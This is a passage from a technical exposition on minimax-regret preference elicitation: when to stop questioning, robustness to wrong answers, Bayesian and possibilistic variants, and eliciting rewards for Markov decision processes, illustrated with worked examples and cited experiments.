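In the first round, B has zero regret because its only rival on the list is itself. The full search finds that D could be better than B by 55, so D joins the list. A then does best against B and D, and the full search finds no option that could beat A by more than D could. The search therefore ends with A as the recommendation, without having added A or C to the list of rivals.

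For products with many attributes, the second and third steps are integer programs. The third step is manageable because pairwise regret is a sum over the terms of the utility function. Each term contributes the upper bound for the rival's combination of attribute values minus the lower bound for the chosen option's, or zero if the two combinations are the same.

Once the person has answered comparison queries, the bounds are no longer independent, so the search has to choose the rival and a utility function together. Each entry on the list then pairs a rival with a utility function.

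The lists stayed remarkably short in Boutilier and colleagues' experiments. The figures for random problems are averages.

| Problem | Possible rivals | Rivals the calculation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 attributes | 278,864 | 7 |
| Random, 30 attributes | $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ | 47 |
| Real estate | 47,775,744 | 7 |
| Car rental | 61,917,360,000 | 63 |

The real-estate calculation took 0.48 seconds and the car-rental calculation took 15 seconds. Boutilier and colleagues attribute the short lists of rivals largely to the structure of the utility functions, which are sums of small terms. Constraint generation always ends because there are finitely many rivals, but it may have to list them all first. On random problems, its running time grew exponentially with the number of attributes. A second formulation represents all the constraints compactly and has better worst-case bounds, but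 Boutilier and colleagues found that constraint generation was usually much faster in practice.

The calculation gets easier as the interview proceeds. As the intervals narrow, some options become clearly dominant, and in the experiments this reduced both the running time and the number of rivals exponentially. The system can also start each calculation with the list from the previous one, since a single answer seldom changes much. If the entries include utility functions, it must first remove the functions that the answer has ruled out, because otherwise it would be guarding against preferences the person has already said she does not have.

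### Which approximations justify stopping

Waiting for the exact minimax regret isn't always practical. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that some applications may allow only five seconds between questions, while five minutes or even several hours may be acceptable when the stakes are very high. If the system interrupts constraint generation, it has a lower bound and an upper bound on the minimax regret.

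The regret against the listed rivals is a *lower bound* on minimax regret, because the adversary can choose only from the list. The regret against all rivals is an *upper bound*, because the system could recommend the current option and lose no more than that. In the first round of the example with D, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is 55. A system that stopped because the lower bound was 0 would recommend B as the best choice, even though B could fall short by 55.

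Only the upper bound can justify stopping, but the lower bound is useful too:

- If the upper bound is within the tolerance, the system can stop and recommend the option that achieves it.
- If the lower bound is above the tolerance, the system needs another question and can ask it without finishing the calculation.
- If the tolerance lies between the two bounds, the system can continue the calculation or ask another question anyway.

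In one car-rental run, the calculation listed 10 rivals in 1.7 seconds and 30 in 8.9 seconds, and finished with 57 after 24.6 seconds. The lower bound on regret rose fastest at the start, so when the regret is large, the bound can soon show that it is still above the tolerance.

The upper bound is valid for any option, however the system found it. The system can therefore use a rough method to choose its recommendation, provided that it searches exactly for that option's worst rival. A rough search may miss the worst rival and underestimate the regret. Regan and Boutilier use a faster approximate search of this kind for agents' reward functions. Its error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%, but they point out that the result is only a lower bound. The approximation is accurate enough for choosing questions, but the system should calculate the recommended policy's maximum regret exactly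 before stopping.

RIGA compares its recommendation only with rivals in its population, because calculating regret over all solutions could take prohibitively long. With a tolerance of zero, it stops asking questions when no solution in the population could be better than the recommended one. Some better solutions were not in the population, so the recommendation still fell short of the real optimum by a tiny 0.09% on average, although a tolerance of zero is supposed to mean no loss.

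A system can also save time by checking its regret less often. Halving and the optimistic-pessimistic strategy choose questions without computing minimax regret, so Regan and Boutilier suggest computing it only after every $k$ questions. Regret cannot rise after a correct answer, so the system never stops too early and asks at most $k - 1$ unnecessary questions. In the exact car-rental simulations, each question took 83 seconds on average. If a check takes that long, checking after every tenth question adds an average of about eight seconds per question.

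Boutilier and colleagues suggest that, between full checks, the system calculate the maximum regret of the option with the highest upper bound on its utility. This takes one search for the worst rival instead of a series. The result is never lower than minimax regret, so relying on it won't make the system stop too early, but it can be considerably higher. Among A, B, C and D, the option with the highest upper bound is D, which has a maximum regret of 80, while minimax regret is 50. A system that used only this check could keep asking questions after minimax regret had reached its tolerance.

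### Why the recommendation is often right before the system can prove it

In the five-question interview above, the system recommends B at the start, A after the first answer and B from the second answer onwards. B is the person's real favourite, so true regret is zero after two questions, and the other three serve only to prove this.

True regret can reach zero before minimax regret does because the recommendation only has to be best under the person's real utility function, not under every remaining candidate. True regret also fell well before minimax regret in the bidding experiment. Regan and Boutilier tested 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown reward values each. Their system found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions but needed up to about 100 on average to prove a policy optimal.

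After two questions in the example, A is worth between 50 and 60 and B between 53.75 and 62.5. If all the values in these intervals are equally likely, B is the better choice for about 78% of people who gave the same two answers, and later questions would not change the recommendation for them. For the other 22%, A is better by about 2.1 on average. The average loss from choosing B is about 0.5 over everyone, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 6.25.

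The system needs the extra questions to identify the people for whom the early recommendation is wrong.

A recommendation can stay the same for several questions because the questions are irrelevant, so stability alone does not make it safe to stop. In the earlier halving interview, the system recommended A after its second question and then asked about C, which could never be the best option. The recommendation did not change, although A was worth 3 less than B. If the proof takes too much effort, the designer should raise the tolerance, or use a trustworthy probability distribution to decide when to stop based on the likely loss rather than the worst-case loss.

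### Limits on the number of questions fixed in advance

An interview can stop once the largest possible loss is within a tolerance set in advance, but the number of questions this takes depends on the answers. If it stops after a set number of questions instead, the answers determine the limit on the loss. A few theorems give both the number of questions and the limit on the loss beforehand. One is the earlier result for halving, which applies to utility functions with a finite number of parameters.

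Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, prove a similar result for a whole curve, a person's utility for money. They scale both money and utility from 0 to 1. They assume utility rises with money, each extra unit of money adds no more utility than the one before, and the slope never exceeds a known number $L$. Each question offers a choice between a guaranteed amount and a lottery over the best and worst amounts.

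Their method is a version of halving the largest gap. It finds the amount whose utility differs most among the remaining candidates, then presents a choice between that amount for certain and a lottery for the best amount. The lottery's probability of the best amount is the midpoint of the candidates' utilities for the certain amount. With $L = 10$, the candidates initially differ most at an amount of 0.1, whose utility could be anything from 0.1 to 1, so the first question is whether the person prefers 0.1 for certain or a 55% chance of the best amount.

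A curve has infinitely many points, so halving the gap at each one would never end. The limit on the slope solves this, because narrowing the gap at one amount also narrows it at nearby amounts. To reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the proof divides the questions into batches of $\lceil 4L/\varepsilon \rceil + 1$, where the brackets mean rounding up. At least two questions in each batch must concern amounts no more than $\varepsilon/4L$ apart. By the time the system asks the second, the first has halved the gap nearby, so the largest gap is at most half its earlier size plus $\varepsilon/4$. Repeating this over successive batches brings every remaining candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the real curve after at most

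$$3\left\lceil \frac{4L}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 2 + \left(2\left\lceil \frac{4L}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil + 1\right)\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

questions. With $L = 10$ and an accuracy of 0.1, this is 4,406. Counting whole batches gives a better limit of 2,005, which is still far more than anyone would answer. Chen and colleagues also give a simpler limit on the error after $m$ questions, $40L \log_2(m)/m$. With $L = 10$, this stays above 1, the whole length of the utility scale, until about 4,900 questions.

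The theorem limits the error in the utility curve, and its proof also implies a limit on regret. In the proof, the gap between the highest and lowest candidates is below $\varepsilon$ at every amount. Suppose the system draws a curve midway between them and recommends the option with the highest expected utility under that curve. Each option's estimated expected utility is then off by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the recommended option is worse than any other by at most $\varepsilon$. This holds for every possible menu of investments or gambles, which partly explains the large number of questions. A system choosing from one short menu can usually reach the same regret much sooner, because it needs to know the curve only where the options differ.

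RIGA also has a limit on the number of questions, fixed in advance. Benabbou and colleagues prove that the number of questions for each population is at most the square of the population's size. The test with a tolerance of zero used ten rounds with populations of 20, so the limit was 4,000 questions, far more than the roughly 43 that the simulated people answered.

These limits are more useful for showing how the number of questions grows with the accuracy required. For a utility function with $n$ parameters of similar uncertainty, each further halving of the permitted regret adds at most about $n$ questions to the limit. For the money curve, each halving more than doubles the limit. A designer who has to tell people how long an interview will take would do better to set a maximum length and report the minimax regret at the end.

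## When answers are wrong or the candidate set is incomplete

The guarantees so far all depend on correct answers. In the starting intervals, A is between 50 and 60, B between 45 and 80, and C between 0 and 48. Suppose the person's real utilities are 50 for A and 80 for B. The system asks whether B is worth at least 55, which was the best question under the worst-case criterion. The correct answer is yes, but she misreads the lottery and says no.

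B's interval becomes [45, 55]. A can now be at most 5 worse than B, so the system recommends A with a minimax regret of 5. If the tolerance is 5, it stops. She takes A and loses 30, six times the stated limit. She would have done better with no questions, because the system recommended B at the start.

The wrong answer removed her real utility function from the candidate set, so the stated limit no longer covers it. The loop only removes candidates, so no later answer can bring that function back.

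More questions can still correct the recommendation. With a tolerance of 3, the current-solution strategy would continue, and three correct answers would make B the recommendation again. But if A is really worth 57, a correct answer that A is worth at least 55 would lead the system to report a minimax regret of zero, because it would then have A at 55 or more and B at 55 or less. A regret of zero is supposed to prove that A is optimal, but choosing A would actually lose 23.

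### Why the mistake stays hidden

A bound query asks about a number inside the current interval, so part of the interval remains possible after either answer. The person can't contradict herself, however many mistakes she makes. The same is true of current-solution comparisons, because the recommendation and its rival are each better under some remaining candidate. Boutilier and colleagues note that their strategies never produce a question that can receive an inconsistent answer. They mention this while setting inconsistent users aside, but they also consider robustness to typical errors critical for widespread use of such tools.

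This is convenient for the calculation because the candidate set never becomes empty, but it also means that the absence of contradictions is no evidence that the answers are correct.

The one faint clue to the false no is a run of yes answers about B. B's real value now lies above its interval, so every later correct answer about B is a yes, and the lower bound rises towards 55. If B's value were equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, five midpoint questions in a row would all get a yes in only one of 32 interviews on average. A designer could treat such a run as a warning, but a system that stops after the first question would not produce one.

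To expose a mistake, the system has to ask a question whose answer it has already inferred. Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, use a menu of four sandwiches, each scored from 0 to 10 for flavour and for price, with higher price scores for cheaper sandwiches. Cheese scores 5 and 9, duck 10 and 0, fish 8 and 4, and ham 7 and 7. The person gives flavour a weight of 0.9 and price a weight of 0.1, so duck is her favourite, with a utility of 9.

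Through inattention, she says that she prefers fish to duck. That answer limits the flavour weight to at most two thirds, which rules out her real weights. Over the remaining candidate weights, cheese has the lowest maximum regret, 0.67, but her actual regret from choosing it would be 3.6. Ham now scores higher than duck under every remaining candidate, so a regret-based strategy gives no reason to ask about that pair. If the system asks anyway, she chooses duck, which requires a flavour weight of at least 0.7 and so contradicts her first answer.

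The contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which answer to discard. The system needs a third answer to decide, and these extra questions add up. If a person gets each question wrong 10% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one mistake in a ten-question interview is 65%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer reduces that chance to 25% but adds 20 questions.

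Repeating a question also works only if the errors are independent, because someone who misunderstands probabilities will misunderstand the same lottery three times. A differently worded question is a better check, and it takes the least effort just before stopping. In the first example, the system could ask "A or B?" before it recommends A. The correct answer, B, would put B back in first place, even though the false upper bound of 55 would remain.

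### A utility function of the wrong form

A candidate set can exclude the person's real utility function even when every answer is correct. The starting intervals may be too narrow, or the person's preferences may not fit the structure of the model. Boutilier and colleagues take the structure of the utility function as given and leave open how to elicit that structure.

Suppose egg replaces ham on the sandwich menu and scores 6 for both flavour and price. The person hates bad scores, so she gives a weight of 0.9 to whichever score is lower and 0.1 to the higher one. Decision theorists call this an *ordered weighted average*. Egg is her favourite at 6, and cheese is next at 5.4. But the system assumes that flavour and price each have a fixed weight.

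At first the system recommends egg, with duck as the rival, and asks her to choose between them. She truthfully says egg. Under the system's model, that means a flavour weight of at most 0.6, and cheese is then better than everything else under every remaining candidate. The system switches from egg, the right sandwich for her, to cheese, the wrong one, and reports a minimax regret of zero, which appears to prove that cheese is best.

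The loss here is small, at 0.6 on a scale of 10, but the reported figure does not limit it. The same check would have caught the problem. If the system asks "cheese or egg?", she says egg, which requires a flavour weight of at least 0.75 and contradicts her earlier answer. A slip of attention could produce the same contradiction, but here she would give the same answer every time the question was repeated.

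### Keeping candidates that an answer contradicts

The simplest repair is to let people say "I don't know" instead of guessing, which avoids the errors that come from guesses. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating this answer as meaning that the utilities of the two alternatives are within a chosen margin of each other. If the person can't decide whether B is worth 55, and the margin is 5, B's interval becomes [50, 60]. Minimax regret is then 10, compared with 5 after a firm answer.

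A system can also apply a margin to firm answers. With a margin of $m$, a no to the question about 55 means only that B is worth at most $55 + m$. This covers small errors but can make the answer much less useful for reducing regret. With a margin of 10, minimax regret is 15, the same as before the question, and covering the mistake in the example would take a margin of 25.

Vayanos and colleagues share the margin among all the answers. They restrict the errors to a set defined by linear inequalities. In a simple version, the person's $k$-th answer is that she prefers $x_k$ to $y_k$, and the system keeps every weight vector $w$ for which some errors $\xi_k \ge 0$ satisfy

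$$w \cdot (x_k - y_k) \ge -\xi_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \sum_k \xi_k \le \Gamma$$

$\Gamma$ limits the total size of her mistakes, and setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary candidate set. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes $\Gamma$ as a threshold of inconsistency in the responses. The paper applies the method with real users on a crowdsourcing site, using a problem about prioritising COVID-19 patients.

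Another approach assumes a limit on the number of wrong answers instead of their size. If one answer may be wrong, the system discards a candidate only after two answers contradict it, so B stays the recommendation after a single no. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too conservative because it allows for enormous errors that are unlikely to happen. Their objection is fair for a person torn between similar options, but less convincing for someone who misreads the question. A limit on the number of errors protects the person in the example, whose misreading caused a 25-point error, too large for a modest limit on size to cover.

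Either limit preserves a worst-case guarantee as long as the errors stay within it. The designer has to choose the limit, and a generous one keeps regret high for longer.

Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, let the system violate any answer at a cost. Their algorithm describes each option by a list of features $\psi(x)$, such as whether a house has a garden or a park nearby, and fits one set of weights to all the comparisons so far:

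$$\min_{w,\ \xi \ge 0} \ \lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_k \xi_k^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (\psi(x_k) - \psi(y_k)) \ge 1 - \xi_k$$

The first term is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours utility functions that use few features. The second penalises each answer that the weights fail to reproduce by a sufficient margin, and $C$ controls the trade-off between the two terms. The system recommends the best option under the fitted weights.

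Violating an answer that conflicts with many others carries little penalty, so that answer has little influence. But the system takes an answer at face value if it conflicts with no others, so a lone mistake about B would go undetected. The larger drawback is that, as Campigotto and colleagues acknowledge, they can neither prove a recommendation optimal under the person's true utilities nor bound how far it falls short, because the system keeps one fitted function instead of a set of functions.

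Adam and Destercke stay closer to minimax regret. They attach a degree of confidence $\alpha$ to each answer, and candidates that contradict it get a *possibility* of $1 - \alpha$ instead of being eliminated. In one version, a candidate that contradicts several answers gets the lowest possibility that any of those answers gives it. The system forms nested sets of candidates, each containing those above a given possibility, and computes maximum regret for each set. It then averages the results, weighting each by the drop in possibility to the next level.

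Applied to the false no about B with a confidence of 0.7, this gives A a regret of

$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 30 = 12.5$$

and B a regret of 15. A is still the recommendation, but 12.5 is above the tolerance of 5, so the system asks "A or B?" The person correctly says B. If this answer also has a confidence of 0.7, B's regret falls to $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 15 = 4.5$, and the system stops at her real favourite.

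If no candidate has a possibility of 1, the answers conflict with one another or with the model, and the gap between 1 and the highest possibility measures the inconsistency. In the sandwich example, the first answer has a confidence of 0.7 and the later preference for duck over ham has a confidence of 0.9. The highest possibility left is 0.3, so the inconsistency is 0.7, but her real weights are among the most plausible again.

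Adam and Destercke claim in their abstract that the method keeps the guarantees of the robust approach without its strong hypotheses. But according to the body of the paper, the averaged regret is an upper limit on the real loss only as long as no errors have occurred. In the example above, the averaged regret is 12.5, but the real loss from taking A would be 30. The method does add a way to recover from errors, and often to notice them.

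### Averaging regret over a probability distribution

Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, keep the current-solution strategy but replace the candidate set with a probability distribution $p$ over weights. No answer ever reduces a candidate's probability to zero as long as the model allows for errors. Writing $u_w(x)$ for the utility of $x$ under weights $w$, they define the *pairwise expected regret* of choosing $x$ instead of $y$ as

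$$PER(x, y; p) = \int \max\{0,\ u_w(y) - u_w(x)\}\ p(w)\, dw$$

The zero inside the integral means that cases where $x$ is better don't offset cases where it is worse. The other definitions follow the same pattern as before:

$$MER(x; p) = \max_{y \in X} PER(x, y; p), \qquad MMER(p) = \min_{x \in X} MER(x; p)$$

If all values in the starting intervals are equally likely, the system recommends B because its maximum expected regret is about 1.5, compared with about 9 for A. B is also the minimax-regret choice.

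The system asks the person to compare the option with the lowest maximum expected regret and its *best challenger*, the rival that gives it that regret. To update the distribution, it needs a model of how she answers. Let $d = x - y$ be the difference between the two options' scores. The model assumes that she perceives a noisy version of the difference in utility,

$$z = w \cdot d + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

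and says that she prefers $x$ when $z$ is at least zero. If the real difference equals $\sigma$, she answers wrongly about 16% of the time, and if it is twice as large, about 2%. Mistakes are therefore common between similar options and rare between very different ones.

By Bayes' rule, the new distribution is proportional to $p(w)$ times the probability of her answer under $w$. This has no simple formula, because the system sees only whether $z$ was positive. If it knew $z$ itself, the problem would be ordinary linear regression. For a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the new mean would be

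$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\Sigma d}{\sigma^2 + d^{\top} \Sigma d}\,(z - d \cdot \mu)$$

The system therefore fills in plausible values of $z$:

1. Draw a weight vector $w$ from the current estimate of the new distribution.
2. Draw $z$ from the Gaussian around $w \cdot d$, restricted to the side of zero that matches her answer.
3. Repeat these two steps to obtain a sample of $z$ values, and compute the regression result for each.
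4. Average the resulting distributions, and start again with the average until it settles.

Bourdache and colleagues state that the average is Gaussian because each distribution in it is. An average of several Gaussian densities generally isn't Gaussian, so this step is an approximation. A large noise parameter $\sigma$ makes the fraction in the formula small, so a single answer moves the weights only slightly.

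The system also approximates the integral by drawing 100 weight vectors, grouping them into 20 clusters and averaging over the cluster centres. An earlier version, in *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression* (2019), compared every pair of options, which was practical for about 100 options. The newer version adapts constraint generation to expected regret and can handle about $2^{99}$ options.

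Bourdache and colleagues tested it on 50 random problems of choosing from 100 items under a weight limit, with five objectives. Each simulated person cared about only one objective, which the system wasn't told. A noise level of 0.01 made 16% of the answers wrong, and 0.02 made 24% wrong. After at most 15 questions, the average recommendation was worth at least 98% of the optimum with noise of 0 or 0.01, and at least 96% with noise of 0.02. The system took around four seconds between questions.

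On the same problems with 24% wrong answers, a method based on ordinary minimax regret finished sooner, but no recommendation at any step exceeded 94% of the optimum, and three quarters were at or below 90%. With expected regret, three quarters of the recommendations were at 95% or better from the sixth question on. The minimax method therefore stopped early with a suboptimal recommendation despite its worst-case guarantee, as in the A/B/C example but on a larger scale.

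On a second problem, assigning 50 agents to five shared resources, the score levelled off at around 86% of the optimum in the worst case, so the good results don't hold for every kind of problem. The tests were also favourable to the system because the simulated people made mistakes according to the same noise model that it used to interpret their answers.

Questioning stops when minimax expected regret stabilises or falls below a threshold, such as a fraction of its starting value. This measure averages the loss against each rival separately and then takes the largest average, so it can understate the expected loss against the best option. Suppose 100 rivals each beat the recommendation by 50 points under a different 1% of the distribution and tie with it elsewhere. Every pairwise expected regret is then 0.5, although the person is certain to lose 50 points.

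### Stopping when a large loss is unlikely

A rule that addresses the loss directly is to stop once

$$\Pr(\text{loss} > \varepsilon \mid \text{answers}) \le \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. Unlike the exact rule, this one allows some candidates to violate the limit as long as they are improbable.

When the answers are correct, stopping on probability can save many questions. In the earlier current-solution interview, minimax regret fell below 5 after four questions. After two questions, if all the remaining values are equally likely, the chance that B falls short by more than 5 is already under 1%, so a system with $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 10\%$ would stop there.

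When a person answers wrongly, the result depends on the error rate the system assumes. Suppose that people answer any question wrongly with a fixed probability, and take the earlier example of the false no about B. If the system assumes a 10% error rate, the chance that recommending A means a loss above 5 is about 17%, so it continues. It can repeat the question, and two correct answers lead it to recommend B, with a 2% chance of a loss above 5. If the system assumes a 5% error rate, the chance for A is only about 9%, so it stops and recommends A, and the person loses 30.

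Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, tested such a rule in simulations with known true preferences. The simulations use the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method in which people state how many times better one option is than another. The logarithm of each stated ratio is the true difference $v_i - v_j$ between the options' log-priorities, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The system estimates the log-priorities by least squares, ranks the options, and normally asks for a comparison between the leader and the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It never asks about the same pair twice.

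The loss is the percentage by which the leader's priority falls short of the best one. For the leader $\ell$, the system bounds the probability of a loss above $\varepsilon$ by

$$\beta_\varepsilon = \sum_{j \ne \ell} F_\nu\!\left(-\frac{\hat v_\ell - \hat v_j - \ln(1 - \varepsilon)}{s \sqrt{R_{\ell j}}}\right)$$

Here $\hat v$ are the estimates and $s$ is the estimated noise. $R_{\ell j}$ measures how weakly the comparisons so far connect the two options, and falls as direct and indirect comparisons accumulate. $F_\nu$ is the distribution function of Student's t, which allows for uncertainty about the noise. Each term is the probability that one rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance. Their sum is an upper bound on the probability that any rival does, but the bound can be loose when several rivals are close.

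The probability remains valid when earlier answers determine later questions, because it is conditional on the answers received. But it depends on a prior for the noise. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend a prior scale of 0.6, based on the usual threshold for acceptable inconsistency in this kind of judgement.

They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of option count (11 or 15) and noise level (three levels). At the highest level, 0.5, a typical error multiplies or divides a ratio by about 1.65, so a person might report a true ratio of 2 as 1.2 or 3.3. Each interview began with as many comparisons as there were options. It then continued until $\beta_\varepsilon$ was at most 10% for a loss tolerance of 5%, or until the system had asked twice as many additional questions as there were options. The last column covers only the runs that the probability rule stopped.

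| Options | Noise | Average additional questions | Stopped by the probability rule | Loss above 5% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 | 68% | 0.4% (0.1 to 1.3) |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 | 51% | 1.8% (0.9 to 3.3) |
| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 | 36% | 7.6% (5.3 to 10.8) |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 | 70% | 0.1% (0.0 to 0.8) |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 | 49% | 3.5% (2.2 to 5.5) |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 | 28% | 9.5% (6.6 to 13.5) |

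The observed rate stayed below the nominal 10% throughout, and far below it when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, the intervals extend past 10%, so the simulations don't show that the rule meets its target there. Many interviews also ended at the question limit without the promised assurance, including 72% of those with 15 options and high noise.

The results depended heavily on the prior. With a prior scale of 0.3, the system stopped sooner, but at the highest noise level 17.1% to 17.7% of the runs it stopped had a loss above 5%. A designer who overestimates people's consistency can therefore get nearly twice the stated risk, and the reported figure won't show it.

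### Exchanging a certain bound for a probable one

The worst-case guarantee is certain to hold only if every answer is correct. If 16% of answers are wrong, independently, the chance that 15 answers are all correct is about 7%. The stated bound holds more often than that because some mistakes do no harm, but the system cannot calculate how often. A probabilistic rule estimates the risk that the bound fails, and it can weigh repeated or contradictory answers.

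Worst-case guarantees that allow for inconsistency can be too demanding to use. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek derive a condition under which an option that wins all its direct comparisons must also rank first once every pair has been compared. With 11 options, even one that wins every comparison by 9 to 1 meets this condition only if inconsistency is no more than about a third of the level usually considered acceptable. In their simulations, 83% to 96% of the options that won all their direct comparisons ranked first, but with 11 or more options, at most 0.2% of these winners met the condition.

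The probabilistic rule's guarantee is only as reliable as its prior and noise model, whereas minimax regret needs neither when the answers are correct. The assumption that errors are independent is especially doubtful, since Campigotto and colleagues list fatigue among the causes of mistakes, and a tired person's errors come in clusters. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek mention fatigue, anchoring and order effects as limitations of their own model, which they did not test with human users.

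Using a probability distribution doesn't fix a utility function of the wrong form either. In the egg example, a distribution over fixed flavour and price weights gives zero probability to the person's real preferences. Adam and Destercke point out that Bayesian updating rescales the probabilities after each answer so that they add up to 1, which hides any conflict. The system treats her contradictory answers as noise and settles on whichever wrong weights fit them best.

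The rule also limits how often a large loss occurs, but not how large it is. A 10% chance of losing 6 and a 10% chance of losing 30 both satisfy $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 10\%$. For someone who makes a large decision only once, the system can also compute the recommendation's maximum regret if one of her answers was wrong, before it stops. In the A/B/C example, this maximum regret is 30 for A and 15 for B.

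## Eliciting the reward function of an agent that acts over many steps

Choosing a house or a rental car is a single decision, but a robot or a heating controller chooses an action at every step, and each action affects the situations it will face later. The options to evaluate are therefore *policies*, rules that give an action for every situation. A *reward function* represents the person's preferences by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Regret-based questioning still works, but a policy may collect one reward hundreds of times and another never, so a wide interval of possible values matters more for some rewards than for others.

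Researchers did most of this work between 2009 and 2022, on small simulated problems. Their experiments are useful for comparing kinds of questions, but they don't show how large a problem a system could handle today.

### How often a policy collects each reward

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$. A reward after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

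The *visit frequency* $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with the same discount for later visits. The value of the policy is then

$$f \cdot r = \sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The effects of the system's actions are known, so it can calculate the visit frequencies of any policy. Only the rewards are uncertain. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. This has the same form as the utility of a product with several attributes, so linear programs can still compute pairwise regret.

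Suppose a cleaning robot works in a kitchen and a hall, starting in the kitchen. At each step it can clean the room it is in or go to the other one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted visits of any policy add up to 10. The owner may strongly dislike the noise the robot makes in the doorway.

| State and action | Possible reward | Visits if it stays in the kitchen | Visits if it goes to the hall and stays |
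|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, clean | 4 to 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Kitchen, go to the hall | −18 to −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall, clean | 2 to 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Hall, go to the kitchen | −20 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying in the kitchen is worth between 40 and 60, and going to the hall is worth between 0 and 70. Moving back and forth earns only negative or zero rewards, so it is never the best policy.

### Regret with a single reward function

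The candidate set $\mathcal{R}$ now contains reward functions. Regan and Boutilier define the pairwise regret of choosing a policy with visit frequencies $f$ instead of one with visit frequencies $g$ as

$$R(f, g; \mathcal{R}) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; (g \cdot r - f \cdot r)$$

and the other definitions follow as before. The kitchen policy has a maximum regret of 30 and the hall policy has one of 60, so the robot should stay in the kitchen.

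A policy can also choose at random, which may lower the minimax regret. Suppose the robot stays in the kitchen with probability two thirds and otherwise goes to the hall. If the hall is better by 30, the expected loss is two thirds of 30, and if the kitchen is better by 60, it is one third of 60. Both are 20, which is the minimax regret when random choices are available. This limits only the average loss, so the owner could still lose 60 if the robot happens to go to the hall. The rest of the example leaves out random choices.

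The formula uses the same reward function for both policies and at every step. For example, suppose one policy goes to the hall immediately and another cleans the kitchen for one step first. The delayed policy makes 1 visit to kitchen cleaning, 0.9 to the doorway and 8.1 to hall cleaning. Under any single reward function, going immediately is worse by at most 6, because most of the reward from the two policies cancels. If the adversary could value a clean hall at 8 for the delayed policy and at 2 for the immediate one, and do the same with the other rewards, the difference would be 69. No owner has such preferences, because someone who likes a clean hall likes it whenever the robot gets there.

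This requirement makes the calculation harder. Planners usually work backwards through the states, solving a small problem at each. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) notes that this approach can handle uncertain transition probabilities under maximin, but does not extend to uncertain rewards. A separate worst case at each state could assume different rewards for the same action. The system therefore has to optimise the whole policy at once, an NP-hard problem, by constraint generation over visit frequencies.

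*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) addresses this difficulty for planning in general. Its algorithm is exact and efficient when the uncertainties at different steps are independent. When they depend on one another, it plans over blocks of several steps. Longer blocks give better solutions but take more computation.

### Weighting uncertainty by visits

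For rewards, the current-solution strategy multiplies each gap by the number of visits. If $f$ is the recommendation and $g$ is the rival policy in the witness, the score of a reward is

$$\max\{f(s,a),\ g(s,a)\} \times \text{gap}(s,a)$$

The system picks the reward with the highest score and asks whether it is at least the midpoint of its interval. In the example, the scores are 54 for cleaning the hall, 20 for cleaning the kitchen, 16 for going to the hall and 0 for going back. The robot therefore asks whether cleaning the hall is worth at least 5.

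If the owner says no, the hall policy is worth at most 43 and minimax regret drops from 30 to 3. If she says yes, regret stays at 30, and the robot asks about the same reward again, this time at 6.5. A no to that second question lowers regret to 16.5, while a yes lowers it to 19.5 and makes the hall policy the new recommendation.

Without the visit counts, the strategy would choose a question about the doorway, which has a gap of 16. Even the helpful answer would leave a regret of 22, because the robot passes through the doorway only once. Halving the largest gap would do even worse, because the question would be about the way back to the kitchen, a reward that neither policy ever collects.

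The score has the same flaw as the original strategy for products. It can be high for a reward that both policies collect equally often, even though such a reward cancels out when the policies are compared. Multiplying the gap by the difference in visits would fix this, as in Braziunas and Boutilier's later scores for products.

### The 2009 experiments

On the 20 random problems described earlier, Regan and Boutilier's system needed up to about 100 questions on average to prove a policy optimal, or two for each of the 50 unknown rewards. By then, the total length of the intervals had fallen only to 67.8% of its starting value, compared with 15.6% under halving. If all 50 intervals had started at the same length, a hundred halvings spread evenly over them would have left only 25%, so the strategy must have concentrated on a minority of the rewards. The others could stay imprecise because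 they could not change which policy was best.

The saving was larger on a problem from autonomic computing, in which a program divides computing resources among applications. Answering a question here may require a demanding calculation instead of a human judgement, because someone has to work out how much an application gains from a given amount of resources. Regan and Boutilier's system asked about roughly 12% of the problem's 900 rewards, compared with 68% when maximin guided the questions.

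Maximin provides less guidance on which question to ask. In the cleaning example, it selects the kitchen because its guaranteed value is 40. That figure gives no reason to ask about the hall, which might be worth 70.

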